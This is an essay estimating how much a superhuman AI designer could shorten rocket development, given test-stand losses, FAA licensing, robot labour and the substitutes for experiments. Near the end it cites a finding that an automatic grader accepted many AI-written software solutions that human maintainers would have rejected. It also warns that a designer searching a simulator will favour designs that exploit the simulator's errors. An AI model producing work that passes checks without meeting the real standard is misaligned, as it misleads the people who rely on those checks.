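On 18 June 2025, the ship for Starship's tenth flight exploded at Massey's, SpaceX's ground-test site near its Texas factory. Nobody was hurt. Spaceflight Now's *Next Starship explodes on test stand* (2025) reports that crews were still loading propellant for a six-engine static fire. According to Weber's summary, SpaceX's early findings pointed to a nitrogen pressure vessel in the payload bay.

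Weber's list of the damage shows how much equipment one stand needs. The explosion wrecked the tower that connected propellant lines to the ship, much of the piping, and the devices that pressurised the methane tanks. It also burned out the control bunker, which Weber expected to take the longest to replace. He estimated that SpaceX would need two to several months before it could fire ships there again.

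To keep testing before the repair was finished, SpaceX adapted a ship transport stand to sit on the launch pad, where a water system could protect the ground and the engines, according to Wccftech. The next ship had fired its engines there by early August, about seven weeks after the explosion. But the pad couldn't serve as a test stand and a launch pad at the same time. NASASpaceflight reports that workers had begun removing the temporary equipment but had to put it back because SpaceX had replaced an engine and wanted to test the ship again.

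The next ship would soon need the stand too. Space Explored (2025) explained on 4 August that the booster's exhaust would wreck the equipment if SpaceX launched with it in place, and that removing it would mean rebuilding it later. Repairs at Massey's would take a few more months.

Before the explosion, SpaceX had been aiming to launch on 29 June, according to Flying's *SpaceX Starship Explodes on Test Stand Ahead of 10th Flight*, but the flight took place 58 days later, on 26 August. The improvised stand therefore kept the delay much shorter than the repair. Some of the delay may have had other causes, since SpaceX also had to prepare another ship, and the FAA didn't close its investigation of the previous flight until 15 August.

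In November 2025 SpaceX lost the first Version 3 booster in a pressure test. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX just fired up its 33-engine Starship 'V3' Super Heavy rocket booster*, partly attributes the long gap before Flight 12 to this loss. The replacement booster first fired in March 2026, about four months later. Faults in ground equipment cut short both that test and a 33-engine firing on 15 April. SpaceX completed a full 14-second firing on 7 May and launched on 22 May.

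Losing the booster probably delayed the flight by less than those four months. The ship for Flight 12 didn't have its static fire until 14 April, so even an undamaged booster would have had to wait for it. Flight 12 launched 38 days later, and SpaceX has since launched a ship 17 days after its static fire. On that basis, the missing booster and the faulty ground equipment together delayed the flight by about three weeks, unless SpaceX had slowed work on the ship because it had no booster to fly it on.

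Having somewhere else to test makes a great difference after an accident. An explosion in May 2026 destroyed a New Glenn rocket and its Florida launch pad. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Origin’s Lengthy Launchpad Repair Extends SpaceX Dominance* (2026) reports that the pad had taken years to build and that Blue Origin would need at least months to recover. Spare stands also have to be far enough apart that an explosion at one doesn't damage another. When the ship exploded at Massey's, a test tank for the new booster was close by. Weber thought the tank looked unharmed, while NASASpaceflight (2025) reported that it had probably suffered some damage.

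Even rare explosions can use up much of a site's capacity. Suppose a stand needs five days for each test, and one test in 50 puts it out of use for 120 days. The average time per test is then

5 + 120/50 = 7.4 days

The stand completes about 49 tests a year instead of 73. If a superhuman designer reduced explosions to one in 500 tests, the average time per test would fall to 5.24 days and the stand would complete about 70 tests a year. Better design can therefore make a site faster without new equipment, provided the explosions come from design errors rather than bad parts or crew mistakes.

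### Limits on launches from Texas

Private companies need an FAA licence to launch from the United States. The agency checks the danger to the public, the company's ability to pay for damage, and the effects on the environment. Passing the environmental review doesn't guarantee a licence.

Until May 2025, SpaceX could launch the full Starship rocket from Texas only five times a year. The FAA's *Notice of Availability of the Final Tiered Environmental Assessment* (2025) describes the review that led to a limit of 25, with at most three launches at night. The FAA published its first draft on 29 July 2024 and finished the review on 6 May 2025, a little over nine months later. In that time it revised the draft and took public comments for about three months, receiving thousands. SpaceX kept flying during the review, launching Starship four times. Starship flew five times in 2025, which the old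 limit would also have allowed.

The Texas limit of 25 launches a year would matter if Starship flew much more often. Roulette reports in *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight with hopes of achieving first round trip* that Musk expects weekly launches by the first half of 2027. At 52 launches a year, SpaceX would have to get the limit raised or launch from elsewhere. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship labeling failed booster landing as ‘mishap’* reports that the company is seeking up to 120 launches a year from three towers in Florida.

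Limits on ground tests may be tighter. The FAA's review covered 90 seconds of licensed static fires a year for ships and 70 seconds for boosters. Five firings as long as the one on 7 May would use up the booster allowance. The limits cover only firings under the licence, so they may not apply to all of SpaceX's ground tests.

### Investigations after failed flights

If a flight goes wrong, the FAA can require a mishap investigation before the next flight. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) mentions nine possible triggers, including debris outside the planned area, a fault in a safety-critical system, and failure to complete a launch or re-entry as planned. The company leads the investigation, but the FAA takes part in every step and must approve the final report and any corrective actions.

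The agency can let flights resume before the investigation ends if it finds that the problem doesn't affect public safety. For six Starship flights, the waits were:

| Flight | Days until the FAA closed the investigation or let flights resume | Further days until the next launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 71 |
| 2 | 100 | 17 |
| 7 | 43 | 6 |
| 8 | 77 | 5 |
| 9 | 80 | 11 |
| 12 | 52 | 11 |

After Flight 1, SpaceX also had to complete 63 corrective actions and obtain a modified licence, which took most of the further 71 days.

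In the other five cases SpaceX launched within 17 days of the FAA's decision. The rocket may have been waiting for permission, although SpaceX would do much of the work of an investigation anyway. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) dates the end of the Flight 12 investigation to 13 July. That was before SpaceX's own target date for the next launch, so the FAA probably caused little delay that time.

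The clearest case of waiting for permission came before Flight 5 in 2024 and lasted about ten weeks. That September, SpaceX complained that licensing a launch took longer than designing and building the hardware. The FAA replied that SpaceX's existing licence allowed more flights like the fourth, and that SpaceX had triggered a deeper review by changing both the vehicle and the flight plan.

A superhuman designer would work faster and so give the FAA more changes to check. The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026) reports the agency's own figures for this work. Six changes to one licence in a year took 10,747 hours of staff time, or nearly 1,800 hours each, about a year's work for one person. Thirteen changes to another licence took 6,846 hours, or about 530 each. These hours should fall, because AI could help companies prepare the documents and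 help officials check them. The FAA would still have to decide how much to trust an AI's analysis of a rocket that an AI had designed.

### The risk to other people

The FAA has good reason to treat test flights cautiously. *We’re Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) uses flight data and recordings to study what happened when ships broke up over busy airspace on Flights 7 and 8. The FAA had predicted "minor or minimal" disruption, but it had to close airspace at short notice, and pilots changed course to avoid falling debris. One pilot, low on fuel, declared an emergency and flew 283 passengers through a debris zone to reach an airport.

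Vogell and colleagues also point out that neither the FAA nor the transportation secretary tried to suspend SpaceX's licence afterwards. They argue that the agency had accepted some danger to airliners by authorising tests on this route. Flying early and expecting failures saves the developer time, but it places part of the burden on airlines, passengers and people under the flight path.

Successful flights affect the neighbours too. In its review, the FAA predicts that a returning booster's sonic boom could reach 21 pounds per square foot inside the closed area, which could break windows, and about 10 pounds per square foot in the nearest towns. A boom of one pound per square foot sounds like a clap of thunder. SpaceX must carry insurance for damage, but insurance doesn't stop the noise from disturbing people at night, so the FAA's limits on night flights would still have a purpose if every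 rocket worked.

### The rules in late 2026

Since March 2026, a single rule, Part 450, has governed all FAA launch licensing. It lets one licence cover several vehicle configurations, flight plans and sites, which the FAA (2026) says means companies need fewer approvals. According to The Vanguard USA, companies have complained that Part 450 made licensing harder when the FAA introduced it in 2021.

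The government wants many more launches and has proposed three sets of changes:

- In July the FAA proposed to waive 13 laws for launch licences. Holland & Knight's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) lists them, including the National Environmental Policy Act, the Endangered Species Act and the Noise Control Act. Reviews like the nine-month one in Texas might then no longer be necessary.
- In October it proposed five changes to Part 450. Companies would submit some parts of their safety analysis once instead of repeating them, for example, and would no longer have to calculate how an explosion might affect people in hypothetical locations.
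- In November it proposed three more, on when an operator must destroy a rocket that goes off course and on how to estimate the danger from an uncontrolled re-entry.

Wiley Rein's *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026) reports that the FAA was taking comments on the November proposals until 9 December and plans a larger overhaul in 2027. The agency also issued one final rule in November, but it made only minor technical corrections.

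These changes would cut paperwork more than tests or safety zones. The Department of Transportation expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035, or about 27 a day. Simpler forms won't free up airspace for them, and AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* notes that the FAA is still working out how to accommodate them alongside ordinary aircraft.

### What money and robot labour could change

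With enough money, new sites and robot labour, a developer could remove many of these limits. Others would become looser but would not disappear.

| Limit | What more resources would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Test articles | Build many at once | The time to make one |
| Stands and pads | Add spares and repair damage faster | Construction time and the need for wide spacing |
| Propellant, water and crews | Remove most shortages | Little |
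| Safety zones | Move tests to remote land or the sea | Airspace and sea lanes that others use |
| Permission | Prepare and check documents faster | Public comment and official judgement |
| Learning in sequence | Shorten the physical work in each round | The number of rounds |

Governments could change permission rules quickly, as the 2026 proposals suggest, but they would have to accept more risk or more harm to the surroundings unless better rockets had reduced both. More resources can't make a remote site as convenient as one near the factory, where engineers can inspect the hardware the same day.

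### How quickly test infrastructure could grow

Robots that can build factories and more robots could also build test stands. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will accelerate thinking before it accelerates physical production. Some technologies might therefore speed up only after robots have built enough infrastructure to run the experiments, and rocket development is a good candidate.

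Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about a year at first, if AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies. One of its estimates is based on US manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that output went into more buildings and machines, they would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

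The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, because it works day and night and faster than an average person, so it pays for itself in five months. But robots on that scale would need new factories, which usually take one to two years to build, so Forethought lengthens the estimate before allowing for cheaper AI labour. The essay also gives the initial doubling time as "a few years" at one point, so the one-year figure is far from certain.

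Doubling could become much faster as robots improve. Forethought suggests an eventual limit of days or weeks, partly because fruit flies can double in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence because nobody knows whether they apply to machines. It recommends choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do, and working out how long development would take. It could identify only one public example, a study of solar power. A similar study of rocket test sites would be more useful here than a general growth rate.

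Demand for robots might also delay the construction of test stands. Forethought expects the first autonomous robots to concentrate on making more robots, because that would be very valuable. A rocket programme would have to outbid robot factories for the same machines and materials.

Even if the number of test stands doubled every year, the extra stands would help some kinds of testing much more than others. Suppose a new engine needs 12 development rounds of 30 days, each depending on the one before, followed by 800 firings that don't depend on one another. Suppose also that each stand can complete two firings a week.

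| Stands | Days for 12 rounds | Days for 800 firings | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 360 | 1,400 | 1,760 |
| 4 | 360 | 700 | 1,060 |
| 8 | 360 | 350 | 710 |
| 16 | 360 | 175 | 535 |
| 64 | 360 | 44 | 404 |

If the programme starts with two stands and the number doubles at the end of each year, it finishes after about 890 days, half the time it would take with two stands throughout. All the saving comes after the first year. During that year the engineers work through their 12 rounds, and extra stands would help only by letting them try several versions at once or carry on after an explosion.

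Robots could help with those rounds sooner by speeding up work on the existing stands. If 20 days of each 30-day round are manual work by a crew on one eight-hour shift a day, robots working around the clock at the same pace would need about seven days. Each round would then take about 17 days, and all 12 would take about 200 days instead of 360. Sites that already run more than one shift a day would gain less, and night firings might still break local noise limits.

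Some of this improvement might not need robots. Forethought expects AI to begin by directing human workers, and roughly estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold, but that figure includes gains from office workers moving into manual jobs and ordinary firms catching up with the best ones. A well-run test site would have less catching up to do, and only so many people can work on one engine at once.

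## Whether a superhuman designer would need fewer tests

Robots and extra test stands can shorten each round of development, but they don't change how many rounds a new engine needs. A superhuman designer might need fewer if it could work out from existing knowledge what people learn by firing engines. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* makes a detailed general case that it could. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The argument about experiments doesn't depend on that conclusion. Most of its examples come from physics, biology and software, so their implications for rockets still have to be worked out.

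Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, by Amdahl's law, minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they expect the limit to be weaker than it looks, because thinking can also reduce the need for experiments. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's would have about 800 years of thinking time during a 30-day round of experiments, and it could use some of that time to look for a way to avoid the next round.

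### Six substitutes for an experiment

Existing observations are sometimes enough to work out the answer. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Einstein's general relativity, which explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory on new data. Yudkowsky and Soares count eight years until that test, apparently from 1911, when Einstein's unfinished theory predicted only half the correct bending of starlight by the Sun. He corrected the figure by 1915 through theory alone, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse agreed with the corrected figure.

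A designer could probably have predicted the failure of the third Falcon 1 launch from ground-test data and textbook physics. Rereading old records costs little and adds no mass to a rocket, but companies keep their test data secret and US export rules restrict sharing it. The records also contain only what somebody measured. For example, there was no record of the shock that broke the Shuttle engine's nozzle until engineers put strain gauges on the nozzle.

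A designer can also look for a faster test that is just as reliable. Engineers did this for the F-1 engine by using explosive charges to test for combustion instability. If an engine becomes unstable by chance in one firing out of 20, engineers need 45 firings for a 90% chance of seeing it. With a charge, they can check for it in every firing. Such a test can save months, but someone first has to build the equipment and show that it reproduces the real failure, because a quick test can miss a fault, as the arc-jet tests of Orion's heat shield did.

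Many weaker tests in parallel can sometimes replace one good test. Suppose a small rig gives the right answer about an injector 80% of the time. If seven such rigs make independent errors, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Seven small injectors cost far less than one engine, and engineers can fire them all in the same week. But if every rig is too small to produce the sideways pressure waves of a full-size chamber, all seven will give the wrong answer. The designer would have to vary the rigs so that they didn't share a weakness.

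Engineers can also combine several tests and separate the effects afterwards. With a balanced pattern, they can estimate the effects of seven changes from eight firings, because each change is present in half of them. Trying one change at a time would take 32 firings to reach the same precision. The method works best when the changes don't interact, but in rocket engines they often do. A designer with a good model of the engine could use more calculation to separate some of these combined effects. More sensors would also help, but they add mass and can cause failures themselves, as one did in the Shuttle's oxygen pump in 1978. An explosion early in a combined test also prevents engineers from collecting the results planned for later in that test.

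A designer could also work on better test equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a bacterium that makes many drugs at once, so that a laboratory needs only one order. Rocket developers might use faster metal printers, mounts that let a crew change an engine in an hour, or sensors that show a bearing's condition without anyone taking the pump apart. These would save time in every later round of testing, but the developer would first have to pay for them and wait for them.

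*If Anyone Builds It* offers the Human Genome Project as a human precedent. Researchers planned to spend 15 years and $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and machines. Reading DNA means repeating much the same measurement an enormous number of times, so a better machine speeds up all the remaining work. Qualification firings are similarly repetitive, but development rounds gain less from better machines because each new fault may need a different kind of measurement.

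Finally, a designer can skip a test by building hardware that works whichever guess is right. Yudkowsky and Soares mention GPS satellites carrying two clocks, one using Einstein's theory and one not. The test satellite NTS-2, launched in 1977, had a simpler arrangement, a correction to its atomic clock that controllers could switch on. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained roughly 38 microseconds a day, as the theory predicted, and switched the correction on.

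Strengthening the structure adds much more weight than adding a switch. Suppose an upper stage weighs 8 tonnes empty and carries 12 tonnes of payload. With the same propellant and final speed, every extra kilogram of structure replaces a kilogram of payload. Making the stage 25% heavier to survive every plausible load would therefore reduce the payload by 2 tonnes, or a sixth. That might be worthwhile for a first flight, since engineers could measure the real loads and trim the structure later, but trimming it would require another round of testing.

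Extra strength also can't cover uncertainty when guarding against one possibility makes another more dangerous. Oxygen that arrived too early or too late could wreck the Shuttle engine, so no fixed valve timing was safe for every possible engine. Software that adjusted the valves during the start might cope with a wider range, if its sensors and valves responded quickly enough.

Engineers can change software even after launch, but a faulty change can prevent them from making any more. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about projects that allow no second attempt (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). NASA's Viking 1 lander had operated on Mars for six years, partly because controllers could correct mistakes. In November 1982, they sent it new battery software that overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and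 the lander never received another command.

### Choosing the most informative test

When tests are slow and thinking is cheap, it makes sense to think hard about which test to run. Engineers can compare tests by their expected information gain, which is how much uncertainty a test should remove on average. If the possible explanations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

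H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the expected gain is

H before the test − average H after the test

Suppose a pump has failed, and engineers think there is a 50% chance that the seal caused it, a 30% chance that a bearing did and a 20% chance that a rubbing turbine blade did. Their uncertainty about the cause is 1.49 bits. They could spin the seal on a bench, run a whole pump with extra sensors, or repeat an engine firing that they are 99% sure will go well.

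| Test | Days | What it shows | Expected gain | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal on a bench | 2 | Whether the seal was to blame | 1.00 bit | 0.50 |
| Whole pump with sensors | 10 | Which of the three causes is right | 1.49 bits | 0.15 |
| Repeat firing | 3 | Whether the engine runs | At most 0.08 bits | 0.03 |

The pump test provides more information, but it is better to start with the bench test. Half the time, the bench test is enough and the engineers finish in two days. Otherwise, they also run the pump test and finish in 12. This order takes seven days on average, three fewer than the ten they would need if they started with the pump test.

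A superhuman designer could do this calculation for thousands of possible tests and far longer lists of causes. It could also consider how useful each result would be, because a test that removes a lot of uncertainty is useless if every possible result leads to the same design. Choosing tests this way is probably the most dependable way to reduce development testing, since it requires only roughly correct probabilities, not a perfect simulation.

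The calculation leaves out any cause that nobody has listed. Engineers can add an entry for "something else" and give it a 10% probability, but they can't easily design a test for it. A repeat firing scores badly in the table partly because its only value is that it might reveal something unexpected, yet the Shuttle team came across many of its engine's faults by running the whole engine. A designer that chose only the tests with the highest calculated gain might stop running the ones that would show its list of causes was incomplete.

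The probabilities also depend on who does the calculation. If a superhuman designer is 99.9% sure that an engine will work, it expects to learn almost nothing from firing it. NASA or an insurer may have no reason yet to share that confidence, so they would learn much more from the same firing. They could check the designer by asking it to predict the results of many tests. A record of accurate predictions for familiar engines would justify fewer tests of the next engine, though the case would be weaker if that engine worked differently.

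### Flying every stage of the Saturn V at once

NASA cut several planned flight tests from the Moon programme simply by deciding to. Wernher von Braun's rocket team had tested the earlier Saturn I in steps. Its first four flights, between October 1961 and March 1963, had a working first stage and dummy upper stages. The team expected to test the much larger Saturn V the same way.

In autumn 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, who had worked on Air Force missiles, ordered "all-up" testing instead. The first Saturn V would fly with all three stages live and a complete Apollo spacecraft on top. Official schedules still put the first crew on the seventh rocket, but Mueller wanted planners to be ready to put a crew on the third if the first two succeeded.

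A simple model illustrates his reasoning. In it, every fault ends one flight, and engineers then fix it. A three-stage rocket needs one flight for each fault, plus three successful flights if engineers add the stages one at a time, or one if all stages are live from the start. A first-stage fault prevents a test of the upper stages in both cases, so all-up testing always saves two flights. The drawback is that an early failure destroys real upper stages instead of water-filled dummies.

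Mueller kept the ground tests. By the first launch, engineers had fired the F-1 and J-2 engines thousands of times and each flight stage on a stand. The third stage had also flown on three smaller Saturn IB rockets in 1966. Ground testing exposed serious faults. A second-stage test article exploded in a pressure test in May 1966, and a third stage exploded in January 1967 because a manufacturer had welded a helium tank with the wrong titanium.

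The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967, and everything important worked. On the second flight, on 4 April 1968, the whole rocket vibrated lengthwise about five times a second, and panels came off the section below the spacecraft. Later, a fuel line to the igniter of a second-stage engine broke and the engine shut down. Because of crossed wires, the signal to close that engine's valve went to a working engine and shut it down too. A similar broken line kept the third stage from restarting in orbit.

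The fuel lines had survived ground tests because frost and frozen air built up on the cold pipe and damped its vibration. In a vacuum, there was no air or moisture to freeze onto it. Engineers discovered this when they ran the lines in a vacuum chamber and the lines broke. A superhuman designer might have noticed the difference beforehand and asked for the chamber test, which was quick and cheap. The information-gain calculation would have strongly favored that test, but only if the designer had already considered the effect of frost.

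NASA fixed the lines and put helium into the first stage's oxygen valves to absorb the vibration. The third Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968, 261 days after the troubled flight, and the sixth took Apollo 11 to its landing in July 1969. The official schedule hadn't allowed a crew on any Saturn V before the seventh. Saturn Vs were flying about every two months by then, so four more uncrewed flights might have added about eight months. Von Braun, who had doubted Mueller's decision at first, later wrote that the landing couldn't have happened as early as 1969 without it.

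Mueller and his engineers were not superhuman, so the case is good evidence that cautious programmes plan flights they don't need. It is much weaker evidence about ground tests, because Mueller's programme still depended on a very large number of them.

### Astronauts on the first Shuttle flight

The first Shuttle flight went further, carrying John Young and Robert Crippen on a vehicle that had never been to space. NASA had designed the Shuttle around a crew, and flying it empty would have meant automating jobs such as lowering the landing gear. The Soviet Union did this with its similar shuttle, Buran, which flew and landed without a crew in 1988. By skipping an uncrewed test flight, NASA saved the cost of the automation and perhaps several months, based roughly on the seven months between the first and second Shuttle flights.

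Besides firing the engines, NASA ran tens of thousands of hours of wind-tunnel tests. Five times in 1977, astronauts released a test orbiter from the back of a Boeing 747 and glided it to the ground. Young and Crippen also had ejection seats, which could help only during parts of the flight.

The flight succeeded, but there were several surprises. When the solid boosters ignited, the pressure wave that travelled up the vehicle was much stronger than engineers had predicted from tests with a small model. It bent a strut on a propellant tank in the nose and pushed a large flap at the tail beyond its normal range. The orbiter also lost 16 heat-shield tiles. During re-entry, the tail flap had to move about twice as far as predicted to keep the nose at the right angle, because wind tunnels had not fully reproduced the behaviour of very hot, fast air.

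The flap had enough spare movement, so the crew survived an error in the aerodynamic predictions. Such margin lets hardware work whichever guess is right. For the second flight, NASA sprayed water into the boosters' exhaust and put water-filled troughs across the openings below them, which greatly weakened the pressure wave.

A single success is weak evidence that the choice was safe. NASA analysts estimated in 2011 that each of the first few Shuttle flights had about a one in nine chance of killing the crew. If so, the crew would have survived about eight in nine such first flights, and the analysis would have seemed correct each time.

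### What succeeding at the first launch would cost

After Starship's first flight failed in April 2023, Yudkowsky wrote online that someone whose most powerful rocket didn't reach orbit and land perfectly the first time wasn't qualified to run a company building human-level AI, and that no other human was either. Many readers took this as criticism of SpaceX, but he explained that the company had been right not to aim for perfection. He argued that a species able to build a safe superintelligence on its first attempt would find a perfect Starship flight easy.

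Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the useful question was how much more it would cost to launch and land a rocket successfully the first time without testing any rocket of similar size. He wrote that an extra 10% would be manageable, a doubling would be a problem, and a tenfold increase would be politically very hard. SpaceX's decision to risk a failure suggested to him that avoiding every failure would have added at least 1% to the cost, and perhaps 10%. He guessed that skipping tests entirely would add much more than 10%, but said this launch was hardly evidence for that.

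Another participant thought Christiano's figures were far too low. He argued that, even on a generous assumption, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would take ten times the budget and time. Christiano accepted this proportional rule as a better guess than steeper ones, under which high reliability would take an absurd number of people. But he put Starship's chance of failing on its first flight at well over 90%, so the relevant cost was that of making failure less than nearly certain, which might be much lower than the cost of removing the last few percentage points of risk. Neither gave cost data from real programmes.

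The other participant, who wrote software, also said that his own new code almost never worked the first time, however reliable it later became. Christiano agreed that engineers need feedback from the world, and that reaching even a 50% chance of success at first launch, at any reasonable cost, would require experiments. He objected to treating "no opportunity to experiment" as the same thing as "can't retry if you fail", since a programme can run thousands of experiments before a launch it can't retry.

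The Saturn V, the Shuttle, SLS and New Glenn all reached orbit at the first attempt, after heavy testing on the ground. Human engineers can therefore already develop a large rocket without a failed launch, but no comparable rocket has worked the first time without ground tests. A superhuman designer would have to go far beyond human practice to produce one that did.

A superhuman designer might not want to get by with fewer tests. Another reply in the discussion pointed out that people who can tolerate failure take on harder problems, or start earlier and accept some failures, because that brings a better return than preparing until success is certain. A superhuman designer would face the same choice. Analysis would take it little effort while rockets stayed expensive, so it would presumably analyse much more before each launch. But Starship's spending rate in 2025 implies that a month's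 delay costs $240 million. If a vehicle cost $100 million, losing one to save a month could still be sensible.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that software engineers experiment constantly, while space probe designers, who can't run many trials, spend much longer getting each detail right and fit as many instruments as possible into one spacecraft. They see this as evidence that thinking can substitute for trials.

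Yet Yudkowsky's essay also describes how the same careful approach failed with Mars Observer. NASA approved the $813 million probe in 1984, launched it in 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when controllers prepared the engine. NASA had good physics, ground tests and earlier probes to learn from, but no ground test reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

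The two arguments are consistent, because Yudkowsky believes that superhuman minds could do what NASA could not. But Mars Observer is evidence only about human engineers. A better designer might well have calculated the leak from the valve's material, or fitted a valve that sealed fully. To do either, it would have had to single out this valve from thousands of parts that seemed adequate, or give every part more protection than a human team would.

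Some AI researchers object to the emphasis on a single attempt. In replies gathered under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Sam Marks says that talk of a "first critical try" plays down how much can be learned from tries where failure is survivable, and Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point. They are discussing AI, where people disagree about how much an experiment on a weak system reveals about a powerful one. Rocket engineers have an easier problem because they can test a real engine at full power and survive a failure.

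### Learning without hands-on experience

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an online essay about whether an AI could invent new technology without trial and error, argues that practice is valuable only because it reveals how some part of the world works. Someone who already knows the rules of noughts and crosses, for example, can see that the centre is a good opening move without playing a game. Replying to critics in the discussion under the essay, its author makes the strongest claim about rockets in this debate, that a designer could build one correctly at the first attempt by running small experiments, some of which needn't involve rockets, to learn the relevant physical laws. The author adds that engineers don't work this way because it usually costs too much.

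Under this claim, other experiments would replace full-scale prototypes, so testing would still be needed. The claim is partly right about current practice, since engineers already pull samples apart, spin turbine wheels and spray water through injectors. How far such experiments could replace full-scale prototypes depends on whether small tests can show what happens when everything runs together at full size.

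One critic responded with an analogy to pinball. Tiny differences in a ball's path grow at each bounce, and every real table has worn bumpers and uneven patches, so he argued that no intelligence could play an unfamiliar table expertly from a photograph alone. But it wouldn't need the thousands of games a person plays, because it could roll the ball over each part of the table from a few directions, hit each bumper at several angles, record everything with a camera and calculate the rest. By this argument, a superhuman designer could greatly reduce the number of experiments but would still need some.

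The essay's author replied that physical laws are much simpler than the details of one table, and that every observation reveals something about them. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, got far more out of existing data than people had, but it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Comparable data for rocketry would be detailed records of a very large number of engines, and only a few hundred large engine designs have ever existed.

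The pinball comparison suits rockets better than the protein one. Engineers know the laws that govern an engine quite well, but they often lack facts about particular hardware, such as the roughness of a printed channel, the friction in a pump or the alloy in a weld. Another critic contrasted rocket engines with planets, whose motion simple equations describe well, and argued that engineers need experiments to find out where their simplified models hold. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* also notes that Newton's mechanics was very useful for reaching the Moon but left many other problems to solve.

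The critic who raised pinball also described the disagreement as one about speed. Both sides might agree that a superintelligence would eventually develop the same technology, but one expects it to do 500 years of research in five weeks and the other in 50 years. These figures are only illustrative, and even 50 years would be ten times the human pace.

### Arguments from biology and software

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what limits a very intelligent system once more intelligence stops helping, and his first answer is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and hardware takes time to build and run. Many experiments must also happen in sequence, which may give a major project a minimum duration. He also lists missing data as a limit. Particle physicists,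 for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back strongly at first, but he expects AI to find more and more ways around them over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, or about ten times the normal speed.

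That estimate is for biology, and he doesn't offer one for rockets. Rockets are easier to test in some ways, because an engine firing lasts minutes while a clinical trial can last years, and engineers can deliberately destroy an engine. But biologists can run thousands of small experiments on one plate of cells, so applying his factor of ten to rockets would be a guess. His argument about sequence applies much better, as Starship's three failed flights in early 2025 showed.

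Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect real-world constraints to hold AI back for longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed wider use, which supplied better data. But this took more than two decades, because at each stage developers could expand the cars' use only as far as safety allowed. They conclude that AI will spread slowly through tasks where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is poor.

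Like a self-driving car, a crewed rocket puts people at risk each time its use expands. Firing an engine on a remote stand doesn't, so SpaceX could break Raptors every few weeks without first earning anyone's trust. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies more strongly to qualification and launch permission than to development firings. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a better mind than the cars' human developers would have found quicker ways to gather the data. The history of self-driving can't settle that, because no such mind has worked on the problem.

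Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further and argues that an AI confined to a data centre couldn't become superhuman at most practical work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that skill comes from practice, that the records an AI would need for practice mostly don't exist, and that simulations can't supply them. As evidence, he cites a software test in which human maintainers would have rejected almost half the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. He describes part of his case as a guess.

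Reed is writing about how AI systems acquire skills, while this section assumes the superhuman designer already has them. He also thinks nobody can simulate a market because people's preferences don't exist as data until they act on them, but that reasoning doesn't apply to engines. His warning about optimizing for an imperfect measure is more relevant, because a designer that searches for the best result in a simulator will tend to find designs that perform better in the simulator than in reality.

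If 1,000 engine designs are equally good, and a simulator's estimates of their performance have independent random errors of about 2%, the top-scoring design will look about 6.5% better than it is. With a million designs, it will look nearly 10% better. A faster designer can search more designs, so it will overestimate its top choice by more unless it corrects for this bias. It can do that if it knows how large the simulator's errors usually are, and test-firing the chosen engine would quickly show whether the correction was about right.
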